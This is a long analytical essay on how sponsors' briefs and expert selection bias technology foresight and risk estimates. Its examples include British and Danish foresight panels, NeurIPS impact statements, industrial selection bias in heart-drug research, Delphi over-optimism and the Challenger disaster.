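The British panels' surveys contained 1,207 statements. For each panel, the organizers listed the ten that respondents had rated as most important, which makes 150 in all. Rasmussen and Borup (2003), in *Den teknologiske udviklings mulige miljøkonsekvenser* ("The possible environmental consequences of technological development"), coded these 150 by their expected effect on the environment. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency, whose Danish name is Miljøstyrelsen, commissioned the work and published every statement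 with its code. A count of the codes gives these totals:

| Expected effect on the environment | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not indicated | 78 | 52% |
| Positive | 50 | 33% |
| Unclear | 20 | 13% |
| Negative | 2 | 1% |

The codes vary by panel. All ten of the energy panel's statements are coded as positive, and all ten of the financial services panel's are coded as having no indicated effect. Of the transport panel's statements, eight are coded as positive, one as unclear and one as negative.

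Neither of the two statements coded as negative mentions any harm. The first is a forecast of new air traffic methods "to greatly increase safely the throughput capacity of European airspace". The second is a forecast that cheaper and better construction will double the rate at which Britain replaces its buildings. Both describe successes, so the coders had to infer that more flights and more demolition would burden the environment.

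Several of the other statements mention hazards, but only as problems that technology or policy will deal with. Membranes will contain liquid leaking from landfill sites, and regeneration will bring contaminated land back into use. The government will hand out equipment to prevent "the growth of an information underclass". Better-designed buildings and public spaces will cut crime by 40% without compromising civil liberties. None of the 150 statements predicts that a new technology will do damage.

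Rasmussen and Borup suggest that the British exercise did not set out to examine environmental questions. That is probably right, and it limits what the table can show. The codes describe the statements that people were asked to judge and chose as most important, not what panel members believed or said in workshops. A member who was very worried about aircraft noise could still have ranked a statement about quieter aircraft highly. The Danish researchers also did not code the other 1,057 statements, some of which may have described hazards that the organizers did ask about but respondents ranked low.

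The coding also has weaknesses. Rasmussen and Borup acknowledge that their categories describe improvements better than harms. They divided positive effects into seven types, such as cleaner production and monitoring, but had only one mark for negative effects. They also gave each statement a single mark, although many technologies would have both positive and negative effects. A forecast that airlines' operating costs per passenger mile would halve counts as positive, no doubt partly because the planes would burn less fuel, but cheaper flights also lead people to fly more. A forecast that chemical systems will let companies recover more than 75% of the oil in a field also counts as positive, though customers would presumably burn the extra oil.

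A stricter coder would therefore have found more than two negative effects, but only by using outside knowledge, as Rasmussen and Borup did for the two they marked, because the statements leave such effects out. The codes also cover only the environment. One statement foresees widespread use of devices that decide the dose and timing of a patient's medicine. It is fairly coded as having no indicated environmental effect, but a device that gets the dose wrong could kill the patient.

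The Danish researchers also had a brief, which was to provide their agency with material for a government report on a green market economy. They chose technologies for closer study based on environmental potential and Denmark's strengths in them. The agency was partly looking for exports, although an environmental regulator might be expected to look for harm.

### Exercises that asked about harm

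The British statements were fairly typical. Borup (2005), in *Green Technology Foresight as Instrument in Governance for Sustainability*, reviewed general national foresight studies and found that they described positive environmental effects but seldom mentioned negative ones. He thought the methods were responsible, because the technologies plainly had environmental consequences that nobody was asking about.

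A Dutch study from 1996 and 1997 suggests how much the hazards found depend on the question researchers set out to answer. The Dutch environment ministry asked TNO, a semi-public research organization, to find technologies that could raise environmental efficiency. TNO's researchers decided to consider whether new technologies might cause new problems as well as solve old ones. They collected about 2,500 expected developments, mainly from existing foresight studies, and grouped the environmentally relevant ones into 81 systems, such as coal gasification and hydrogen for vehicles. They then compared each system with whatever did the same job at the time, looking at fossil fuel use, scarce materials, emissions, waste and land. About 60 of the systems were mostly better for the environment, and another 20 had both good and bad effects.

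That is a quarter of the systems, compared with two of the 150 British statements. The gap exaggerates the effect of the brief, because the Dutch team had already discarded technologies with little environmental relevance and, unlike the Danish coders, could record a mixed effect. Still, much of the Dutch team's raw material came from the same kind of optimistic foresight study, and the team found hazards when it assessed each technology for them.

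A green purpose does not guarantee that a project will look for hazards. In 2002 and 2003 the Danish science ministry ran a "green technology foresight" with a panel of 18 people, mostly managers and researchers. The panel's brief was to start from known environmental problems, look for technological solutions, and recommend innovations with business potential. Borup notes that the panel worked systematically only with positive effects. It recommended more wind power, energy-saving buildings, environmentally friendlier farming and green product design.

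Borup's own research group took a different approach to wind power, combining foresight with life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to scrap. Their survey at a wind energy conference asked when each of 24 developments would happen, as in a Delphi survey, and how beneficial or harmful each would be to the environment. The researchers concluded that discarded fibreglass blades would become an important waste problem, very visible in Danish disposal statistics by around 2020. A panel looking only for solutions would have had little reason to think about a wind turbine after it stopped working.

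### The later Danish foresight

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency paid for another foresight exercise in 2004 and 2005, on nanotechnology, biotechnology, and information and communications technology (ICT). The agency's *Green Technology Foresight about environmentally friendly products and materials* states that the objective was to identify both environmental potentials and risks over each technology's whole life. Jørgensen and Jørgensen, in *Green technology foresight of high technology*, point out that foresight exercises often promote visions of high technology. The researchers on this project treated such visions as claims to investigate, using interviews, workshops and life cycle assessments.

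Andersen and Rasmussen (2006) report the nanotechnology part in detail in *Nanotechnology development in Denmark*. The table lists some of the project's findings alongside British top-ten statements on similar subjects.

| British statement, 1995 | Hazards in the Danish foresight, 2004–05 |
|---|---|
| Teleworking and teleshopping cut expected transport demand by 20% | Home working may favour private cars over public transport; e-business may mean more small, urgent deliveries |
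| A quarter of the population uses a portable computer and communicator | More electronic waste; possible health effects of radiation from wireless devices; interference between devices |
| Engineered plants and microbes clean up contamination | Uncertain negative consequences of using biotechnology for clean-up |
| Industry widely uses simple techniques miniaturized down to the molecular level | Free nanoparticles may enter the lungs and brain; nanotubes may resemble asbestos in their effects |

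The Danish researchers also warned that crops for bioethanol and bioplastics would compete with other uses for farmland. None of the 150 British statements described a similar hazard. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, only 2% of the materials used to make ICT equipment end up in the product. Some of the hazards the project identified came from people's behaviour rather than from a device. Cheap sensors, for example, could help officials measure pollution in a lake, but the agency noted that they might also weaken efforts to stop it at its source.

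The ten years between the two exercises explain part of the difference. Most of the evidence on nanoparticles was new. In 2004, an experiment found that carbon molecules called buckyballs caused brain damage in fish, and the Royal Society published a major report on nanoparticles. The earlier British panels could not have cited either. Wireless devices were also far more common by the time of the later exercise. But a transport planner in 1995 could have worked out that home workers might make other trips, and competition for farmland was predictable because farmland is limited.

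The exercises differed in other ways too. The Danish one studied three technologies in depth, while the British one covered 15 sectors with one-sentence statements. The Danish sponsor was an environmental regulator, which has reasons to want hazards on the record. The comparison therefore can't show how many of the extra hazards came from the wording of the brief.

The Danish nanotechnology researchers themselves provide better evidence. In 2004 the science ministry ran a separate foresight exercise on nanotechnology that included risks. Most of the researchers had not considered the risks of their field before, and Andersen and Rasmussen call the exercise an "eye-opener" for many of them. The researchers worked with the materials every day, so they had access to the subject but had never had to think about its risks. An international debate about nanoparticles was growing at the same time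 and probably also made them more aware of the risks, as Andersen and Rasmussen acknowledge.

A sponsor who asks experts about hazards may still learn little if the experts don't know much about them. Quite a few of the researchers Andersen and Rasmussen interviewed had trouble discussing environmental effects at all. One, who hoped Denmark would move into organic electronics, said, "I don't know if computers pollute?" Others saw no environmental risks in nanotechnology.

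### A conference that required both sides

In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work, covering positive and negative outcomes. Authors who thought this did not apply to their paper could say so. The conference did not fund the research, but publication there helps a researcher's career, so its rules worked much like a sponsor's brief.

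Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected 1,898 statements and counted the positive and negative words in them. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones, so about 44% of these words were negative. Since a typical research paper has little reason to mention harm, this suggests that the rule requiring the statements did get authors to write about it.

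Word counts are a crude measure, though, and the averages could overstate or understate how much authors wrote about harm. A standard list would probably count two words in "Our method reduces bias and prevents errors" as negative, although the sentence describes a benefit. Machine-learning papers contain many such words because researchers routinely use "noise", "loss", "attack" and "failure" as technical terms. "This could help governments to identify protesters" describes a serious hazard but may contain no negative words. The averages also don't show whether the harms were the important ones.

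Academic authors opted out in 11% of cases and industry authors in 7%. The lower industry rate does not rule out that employers discourage their staff from discussing consequences. Academics probably write more of the purely theoretical papers, for which opting out is most defensible, and a company researcher can fill in the section with benefits without naming a hazard.

Ashurst and colleagues emphasise that authors had little to gain from describing harms frankly, and that the conference had not made clear what a good statement should contain. Researchers may also sincerely expect their work to do more good than harm, or they would have chosen a different project. These explanations call for different remedies, since clearer instructions would help an author who is unsure what to write but not one who fears that candour will put off reviewers.

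Authors also wrote their compulsory NeurIPS statements after finishing the research, when they wanted it accepted. A hazard they thought of then might change a paragraph, but it was unlikely to change the project. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021.

### Grant rules that require promises

Funders can ask about consequences before the research begins, but they usually ask about benefits. Many require applicants to explain how their work will help society or the economy. In *Promising Impact*, Gaillard compares applications to the Dutch national research funder from before and after it made impact plans compulsory. He argues that such rules encourage systematic overpromising because they are based on the assumption that discovery leads predictably to social benefit, and they reward applicants who write as if it did.

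Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed senior academics in Britain and Australia for a 2017 paper on impact statements in grant applications, and many described exaggerating or inventing the impact they promised. The interviews show that some applicants knew they were writing what the funder wanted to read, but not how common the practice is, because people who agree to talk about it may be unusually cynical about it.

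Research on impact plans is mainly about exaggerating benefits rather than hiding hazards, but the two could easily be connected. An applicant with two pages for impact will not use one of them to describe dangers if the assessors give marks only for benefits. An applicant who has promised that a new coating will save energy may also be slower to ask whether it sheds particles.

Grant rules can change the subject of research too. One Danish nanotechnology researcher told Andersen and Rasmussen that applicants had to name an area of application, and that because the work was expensive, they were pushed towards valuable areas such as medicine. Andersen and Rasmussen's rough estimate was that 80% of Danish nanotechnology research had some medical orientation, even where the same materials had many other uses. A laboratory that designs particles for drug delivery may have no reason to study what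 they do in a river. Company money may similarly affect which topics social media researchers choose.

A funder could also require work on hazards. The action plan from the 2004 Danish nanotechnology foresight exercise recommended that every project set aside money for environmental, health and ethical questions. That money would pay for someone to look for hazards, which a paragraph in an application does not do.

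### Briefs that openly choose a mood

Some sponsors say openly that they want optimism. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held a worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to describe a world in 2045 where artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things as well as people can, had existed for at least five years. The rules excluded dystopias and major wars. The institute reasoned that films and novels supply plenty of AI disasters, and that people will find it hard to steer towards a good future they have never pictured.

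This is clearly an optimism mandate, but the sponsor was not selling AI and had spent years warning about it. The contest also asked entrants to explain how their world had kept powerful AI safe, so an entry could include hazards as long as someone had overcome them by 2045. An entrant who thought of a danger with no plausible solution would have had to leave it out or invent a solution.

Project Hieroglyph, which the novelist Neal Stephenson started with Arizona State University, had a similar purpose. Stephenson thought that science fiction had become too gloomy and that engineers had stopped attempting large projects. He wanted stories about ambitious technologies that a young engineer could imagine building, and the project published an anthology of them in 2014. The stories are clearly not a risk assessment. An openly optimistic brief is less misleading than a vague one, because readers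 know that the writers left out the bad news on request. The stories could still mislead people if someone later cited them as a forecast.

Armed forces, by contrast, commission studies that look for threats. In threatcasting, a method that Arizona State University has developed with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, participants imagine a person harmed by some future threat, then work backwards to what could have prevented it. France's defence innovation agency hired science fiction writers, known as the Red Team, to invent threats that the country might face between 2030 and 2060. The stated aim of both is to avoid surprise. Missing a real threat could lose a war, whereas reading about false alarms takes only a few hours, so it makes sense for the military to ask for too many hazards.

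A threat brief directs attention to what enemies, criminals or accidents might do to the sponsor's side, and much less to what the sponsor's own weapons might do to others. An army also has some interest in hearing about threats that justify a larger budget. These exercises probably produce a longer list of hazards than an aspirational contest would, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

No study appears to have compared the hazards identified in the two kinds of exercise. Arizona State University has hosted both, which would make a comparison easier than usual. Researchers could give both groups the same technology, change only the instructions, and have independent judges count and rate the hazards in the results. Comparing the existing stories and reports would not show whether the brief made the difference, because a novelist who volunteers for hopeful fiction and an officer who studies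 cyberattacks would probably imagine different futures even with the same brief.

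## How the choice of experts changes the forecast

Two panels with the same brief can produce different forecasts if their members differ. A sponsor who chooses the members can therefore change the forecast without asking anyone to lie, and sometimes without meaning to. The philosophers' models of selective funding cover laboratory research, where a funder repeatedly chooses among teams. For foresight panels, the evidence comes from comparisons of more and less specialised experts, later checks of old forecasts, and experiments on wishful thinking.

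### Heart drugs and the quick way to test them

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, and in the late 1970s some cardiologists hoped that drugs to suppress the irregular beats would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could also make the heartbeat worse. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, judged a drug by whether it reduced the irregular beats, which a trial could show in days or weeks. A trial of survival took years and cost far more.

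Drug companies looked for partners among researchers who used the quick method. These researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Their method gradually became the default, even for cardiologists without company money. In 1989 a randomized trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had caused tens of thousands of deaths, possibly hundreds of thousands.

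Morganroth had recommended the same methods before companies funded him, so he could truthfully say that their money had not changed his mind. Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and companies then cancelled his contracts. Holman and Bruner treat this as selection, because the companies stopped funding him but did not fight his findings. But other cardiologists may have heard about it and concluded that investigating side effects could lose them funding, so we cannot fully separate selection from pressure in this history.

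### A worked example

Suppose 100 teams study a real hazard. Half use a method that detects it 80% of the time, and half use one that detects it 20% of the time. A company pays for one round of studies, then renews funding only for the teams that reported no hazard. The table shows the average results.

| Round | Teams with the sensitive method | Teams with the insensitive method | Studies that report the hazard |
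|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| 3 | 2 | 32 | 8 of 34 (24%) |

If the company continues, the share falls towards 20%, the detection rate of the insensitive method. This happens without any team changing its method or misreporting a result. The company doesn't need to understand the methods, because it only has to stop paying for results it dislikes.

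Selective funding can work without making the hazard disappear from the literature. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who worry about such funding in research on technology companies, point out that it can be enough for the funded scientists to persuade regulators that a controversy continues. A regulator who sees 32% of studies reporting a hazard could easily conclude that the science is unsettled.

The fall in the table depends on the rejected teams stopping work. If other funders support them, they will produce 34 reports of the hazard in round 2, and the total will be 50 of 100 studies again. If the company's teams can afford two studies each while the others do one, 66 of 150 studies, or 44%, will report the hazard. A company therefore has less influence in a field with plenty of other funding.

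A reviewer could also undo the effect by sorting the studies by method. In round 2, eight of the ten studies that used the sensitive method report the hazard, compared with eight of the other 40. But the reviewer would have to know which method to trust, and the cardiologists disagreed about that.

### The simulation and its assumptions

Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers, partly to rule out pressure, since simulated researchers don't fear losing contracts. In the model, patients do well 50% of the time without a drug and 45% of the time with it. Each researcher tests whichever option they currently believe is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update that belief based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Researchers use different methods, so they measure different success rates for the drug.

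The company funds anyone whose method gives the drug an average success rate above 48%. If these rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points, about one researcher in six would qualify. Each researcher already runs 50 to 100 trials a round, and funding adds 20 or 100 more.

Company money also affects whose methods newcomers copy. When a researcher leaves, a newcomer copies the method of someone in the community, and the chance of copying each person is proportional to the number of trials they run. Suppose 20 researchers run 75 trials each, and the company pays three of them to run 100 more each. The chance that the newcomer copies one of those three rises from 15% to 29%.

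The more the company spent, the less often the simulated researchers settled on the right answer. A public funder made things worse if it rewarded productive researchers, because some of them were productive thanks to the company. The funder helped if it ignored the trials that the company had paid for. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had nobody to favour and its money had no such effect.

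In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object that the simulated company knows the bias of each researcher's method in advance, which no real company could. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company had to learn from results and made half its choices at random to avoid committing too early to the wrong people. The company still drew scientists away from the truth, most easily when their methods varied a lot. Adding a funder who chose projects at random counteracted much of the effect. They also doubt that a public funder could ignore company-funded work, because researchers disclose their funding so unreliably.

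Real researchers may resist selection better than simulated ones, who never improve their methods. Winkle improved his, and several company-funded cardiologists took leading roles in the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers. Official rules can also leave a company less to select from. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for getting a medicine onto the market reduce the variety of methods. But if the official method were the insensitive one in the worked example, four in five studies would miss the hazard no matter who paid for them.

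The simulations do not show how common selective funding is. A discussion of idealized models in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats Holman and Bruner's result as a counterexample to the belief that industry money distorts science by corrupting researchers. A counterexample is enough to show that ethics training and conflict-of-interest statements can fail even when everyone complies. Measuring the effect would require records of which teams a company considered and rejected.

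### Specialists and outsiders on a panel

Sponsors of foresight exercises also select people, often by reputation. In co-nomination, where experts name other experts, productive and well-connected people are likely to get the most nominations, and past funding may have helped make them productive. This resembles the simulation only loosely, because a panel produces opinions rather than trials and usually meets for one exercise.

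The mix of experts on a panel can change the forecast a great deal. Delphi surveys often report the median answer. Suppose the developers of a technology all expect it in five years and outside experts all expect it in ten. The median will be five years if developers make up 60% of the panel, and ten if they make up 40%. The forecast changes even though no expert's opinion has, and the organisers could defend either choice of panel.

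Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, compared how optimistic different groups of experts were in the German Delphi survey of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998. Respondents who rated their own knowledge higher were more optimistic. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people who worked in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised, how innovative it was, and whether it offered a chance of economic leadership.

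Tichy attributes the optimism to the experts' involvement in their subject and to their underestimating how hard it is to implement an innovation and get people to adopt it. The optimism was greatest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. This fits his explanation, because when an idea is technically easy, the main remaining risk is that customers, staff or regulators won't accept it, and a specialist in the technology may know little about these groups.

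He considers self-rating an appropriate way to find specialists, and objects only to panels made up entirely of them. He recommends panels that mix levels of expertise, kinds of knowledge and employers, and thinks Delphi surveys have an advantage here over small panels of specialists.

The Austrian survey's purpose may also have encouraged optimism. Austria's science and transport ministry started it in 1996, with a budget of about $700,000, to find niches in which the country could lead within 15 years, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight*. Tichy (2001) explains in *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* that the method relied on people who were developing the relevant technologies. An engineer whose firm worked in one of these niches might call the niche promising because she believed in it, because government support might follow, or both.

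Tichy compared groups of experts with one another. When he wrote in 2002, the Austrian survey's 15-year horizon had more than a decade to run, so the specialists could in principle have been right and everyone else too pessimistic.

### What happened to the British forecasts

Later checks of expert forecasts make this less likely. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, checked the forecasts of three panels from the British programme of the 1990s. The experts had expected about two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had done so by 2006. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. Those forecasts had also been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

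Random mistakes are a poor explanation, because some developments would then have arrived earlier than forecast and others later. *From Nobel Prize to project management* applies this reasoning to other forecasts. If poor data or unsuitable models were to blame, the errors should average close to zero, but they consistently lean in one direction.

Brandes makes a case that experts gave early dates on purpose, a practice called strategic gaming. The programme's priorities influenced who got research money, and a government that wanted science to create wealth would presumably prefer technologies that would pay off soon. Delphi answers are also anonymous, so an expert who exaggerates does not risk embarrassment ten years later. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, similarly argues that research on business forecasts underrates the deliberate "cooking" of figures to get ventures started.

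However, a Delphi respondent has a weaker motive to distort a forecast than the promoter of a single project. One answer among many barely moves a median, so a distorted answer would achieve little unless many respondents did the same. Predicting an early date could even backfire, because a minister might ask why the state should pay for something that industry will deliver in five years anyway.

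Several other explanations are possible:

- The experts may have sincerely expected faster progress. Tichy's results fit this, but they fit gaming too, because the people most involved in a technology usually have the most to gain from funding for it.
- The exercise was rushed, and the Royal Society reported pressure on panels to draw conclusions before they had fully analysed their data. Haste could explain careless answers, but it does not explain why the errors were mostly in one direction.
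- Some of the programme's statements combined several conditions, such as a large fall in crime with no loss of civil liberties. If a statement has three independent conditions and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of all three is only 51%. A respondent who considers each condition likely may not notice how much the combination lowers the odds.

To tell gaming from sincere optimism, somebody could ask the same experts again in private, with a reward for accuracy and no research money at stake. Experts who had been gaming would give later dates, while sincere optimists would give the same dates as before. The British survey made no such comparison, so its results cannot show how much gaming there was.

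### Wishes and probabilities

Other surveys do support the explanation that the optimism is sincere. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, a guide to methods, notes that participants in many forecasting surveys rate desirable developments as more likely than undesirable ones. The guide also describes a correction that Philipp Ecken and his colleagues published in 2011. Experts rate how desirable and how probable each development is, and the analyst adjusts the probabilities for the influence of desirability.

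For example, suppose experts' probability estimates rise by four percentage points for each extra point on a five-point desirability scale. If an expert gives a welcome development the top score of 5 and a 70% chance, adjusting the estimate to the scale's midpoint of 3 lowers it to 62%. If the same expert gives a toxic spill a desirability of 1 and a 20% chance, the adjustment raises the estimate to 28%. Desirability bias can therefore lead a panel to underestimate the probability of a hazard even when every member has thought of it.

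This kind of correction can go too far. People work to bring about developments they want and to prevent those they fear, so desirable developments may really be more likely. Experts may also come to approve of whatever they consider inevitable. In both cases, desirability and probability would be correlated even if nobody were biased.

Repeated rounds may not remove the bias either. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright pointed to shortcomings in the research on whether techniques such as Delphi are valid. If most panel members share the same hope, the feedback between rounds will mainly show each member that the others agree.

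People also drop out between rounds, and *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that those who leave may be more likely to dissent than those who stay. In the Korean foresight survey, about a quarter of the first-round respondents did not answer the second round. If sceptics had made up 30% of the original respondents and half of those who left, they would have made up only 23% of those who remained. The group would have seemed more confident even if nobody had changed an answer.

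A financial stake may be enough to make people optimistic. In an experiment reported in *Unrealistic Optimism about Exogenous Events*, researchers asked people to guess a number and paid them for accuracy. A second group's pay also depended on the number itself, which they could not influence, and this seemed to make their guesses optimistic. A sponsor's money might affect a forecaster in the same way.

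### Looking for risks and looking for opportunities

Experts can only rate a hazard too low if they have thought of it. In *Imagining futures*, Stingl and Geraldi (2023) studied how people come up with risks and opportunities. They gave 42 master's students the same description of a student group project, split into 58 pieces of information that the students could open on a screen in any order. For 12 minutes, 19 students looked for risks and 23 looked for opportunities. The researchers recorded the order in which the students opened the pieces, then interviewed them.

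| | Looking for risks | Looking for opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Searched passively, mostly in the order shown | 9 of 19 (47%) | 0 of 23 |
| Searched with a deliberate strategy | 3 of 19 (16%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Items identified | 89 | 106 |
| Items that combined several facts | 19% | 36% |
| Items that proposed something to do | 15% | 73% |

The remaining students developed a strategy as they went along or afterwards described one that did not match what they had done. If the nine passive searchers had been spread randomly among the 42 students, the chance of all nine being in the risk group would have been about 1 in 4,800. But the people who classified the interviews almost certainly knew which task each student had, so their expectations may have affected the count. The record of the order in which students opened the information doesn't have this problem, and it also showed that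 the risk group kept closer to the order on the screen.

Although students searched less deliberately for risks than for opportunities, they found about as many of each, averaging 4.7 risks and 4.6 opportunities. But the risks were more often things that a student recognised in a single piece of information, such as a group member being an exchange student. One of the less common risks combined three facts: most members were shy or disliked presenting, the presentation counted for 20% of the grade, and everyone had to take part. Many hazards of new technologies also come from a combination of things that may each look harmless on their own, such as a solvent, a night shift and a closed window.

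The order of the information matters because the sponsor or its project team usually prepares the briefing papers. If experts look for risks by reading these papers and reacting to familiar warning signs, they will probably find the dangers that the papers make visible. A sponsor could narrow the search without restricting the question, for instance by sending experts forty pages on performance and one on disposal.

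The students had no formal training in risk management and no sponsor to please, and Stingl and Geraldi caution that professionals may search differently. The experiment also had no list of correct risks, so the number each student missed is unknown.

### How much is left for sponsors to explain

People are optimistic about technology without any sponsor pressing them to be, so only part of a panel's optimism can count as evidence of a sponsor's influence. The error in a forecast has roughly three components:

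error = ordinary optimism + effect of choosing the panel + effect of the stake

Ordinary optimism is the error that a random panel of qualified experts would make if they had nothing to gain from the answer. The error may grow if the sponsor chooses the experts, or if the experts have something to gain. Brandes measured only the total error. The differences Tichy found between groups suggest that the choice of panel can matter, and the guessing experiment suggests that a stake in the answer can too, but neither result provides a figure we could subtract from the British error to isolate ordinary optimism.

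Ordinary optimism alone could explain the direction of that error, so the British result is compatible with sponsor influence but is not good evidence of it. The optimism found in other surveys also doesn't show how optimistic experts would be without sponsors, because the experts in those surveys had employers and funders too.

A panel of enthusiasts is hard to object to, since specialists know the subject best. Tichy's advice on mixed panels is useful partly because critics can check a panel's makeup without having to prove what the sponsor intended. They can count how many panellists work on the technology and see who they work for.

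### Early dates and missed harms

Most of the evidence on panels is about predicting when technologies will arrive, but an expert can be wrong about the date and still be right about the harm. A chemist might expect a new pesticide five years too early and accurately predict that it will kill bees. The error might help, because regulators would start preparing sooner. Another chemist might get the date right and never think of bees. Under Brandes's check, the first forecast would be a failure and the second a success.

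The two kinds of error may still have a common cause. Tichy thinks specialists underestimate the problems of putting innovations into practice, and some of those problems are hazards. A toxic by-product can delay a factory for years and also injure its neighbours, so an expert who overlooks it will predict too early a date and miss the harm. But many delays have harmless causes, such as high prices or customers who are happy with what they have, and some hazards, such as the electronic waste from portable computers, don't delay a technology at all.

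Researchers could ask the same experts about dates and harm, then check whether those who expect the earliest dates also expect the least harm. The Danish wind energy survey asked its experts about both, and their individual answers could show whether this pattern holds.

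## How risk estimates differ between managers, engineers and outside reviewers

People can also notice a hazard but underestimate its risk. This section covers three American cases in which outsiders checked an official risk assessment and disputed it: the Space Shuttle, an animal disease laboratory planned for Kansas, and Boston University's laboratory for dangerous infections. Each assessment came from an agency that wanted to go ahead with the project, or from its contractors.

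### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets and let hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

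The engineers' figure was close to the historical record. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, and about 1 in 25 (121) had failed. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so a fairer figure for mature rockets was perhaps 1 in 50. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk.

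The managers did not base their figure on a comparable calculation. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no people. In a 1985 document on the safety of launching plutonium power supplies, they wrote that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or should be. The officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probabilities, but that did not explain why their figure differed so much from the engineers' judgment.

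According to the NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA's early risk estimates for the Apollo Moon programme were disturbingly high, and the agency stopped doing risk analysis to avoid public concern. It also avoided risk analysis for the Shuttle, so there was no official calculation to contradict managers' estimates.

The disagreement was not simply between engineers and managers, as estimates of the risk from the Shuttle's main engines show:

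| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers had a commercial reason to be confident, although they also knew the engines well. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk would be 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the known faults that nobody had fixed.

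The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before the accident were weak evidence for the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight, because even at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance of such a record is 79%. The accident was much more informative, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 at the managers'.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights, using a modern risk model and the knowledge gained from 30 years of flights. According to a collectSPACE news story, the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. By this calculation, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten. The new figures may be somewhat high, though, because if they are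 right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 7%. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

### Why NASA kept flying with damaged seals

The O-rings were not supposed to erode, but after several flights engineers found that hot gas had eaten into them or blown past them. On a flight in January 1985, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Although the bridge is still standing, it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack.

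The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people repeatedly accept a warning sign until it seems normal. She studied NASA's records and interviewed participants for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argues that engineers and managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, analysed each new sign of damage, judged the risk acceptable, and used that judgment as the starting point for the next one. This did not depend on anyone lying, and they were following NASA's rules for reviewing such problems.

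A simpler explanation for the Challenger launch is that managers gave in to schedule pressure. NASA had already postponed the flight several times. On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals would be at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier launch. Managers at Marshall challenged this. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the conference call, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The presidential commission concluded that they did so to "accommodate a major customer". Marshall's managers knew about the engineers' objection but did not tell the officials who made the final launch decision.

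Vaughan rejects the idea that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. Thiokol's engineers had also accepted the erosion for years, and their evidence about cold looked weak that night. The managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather. The commission later compared all the flights and found damage on three of the 20 with seals at 66°F or warmer, and on all four of the colder ones. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The managers could have missed this pattern in good faith because they left out the undamaged flights.

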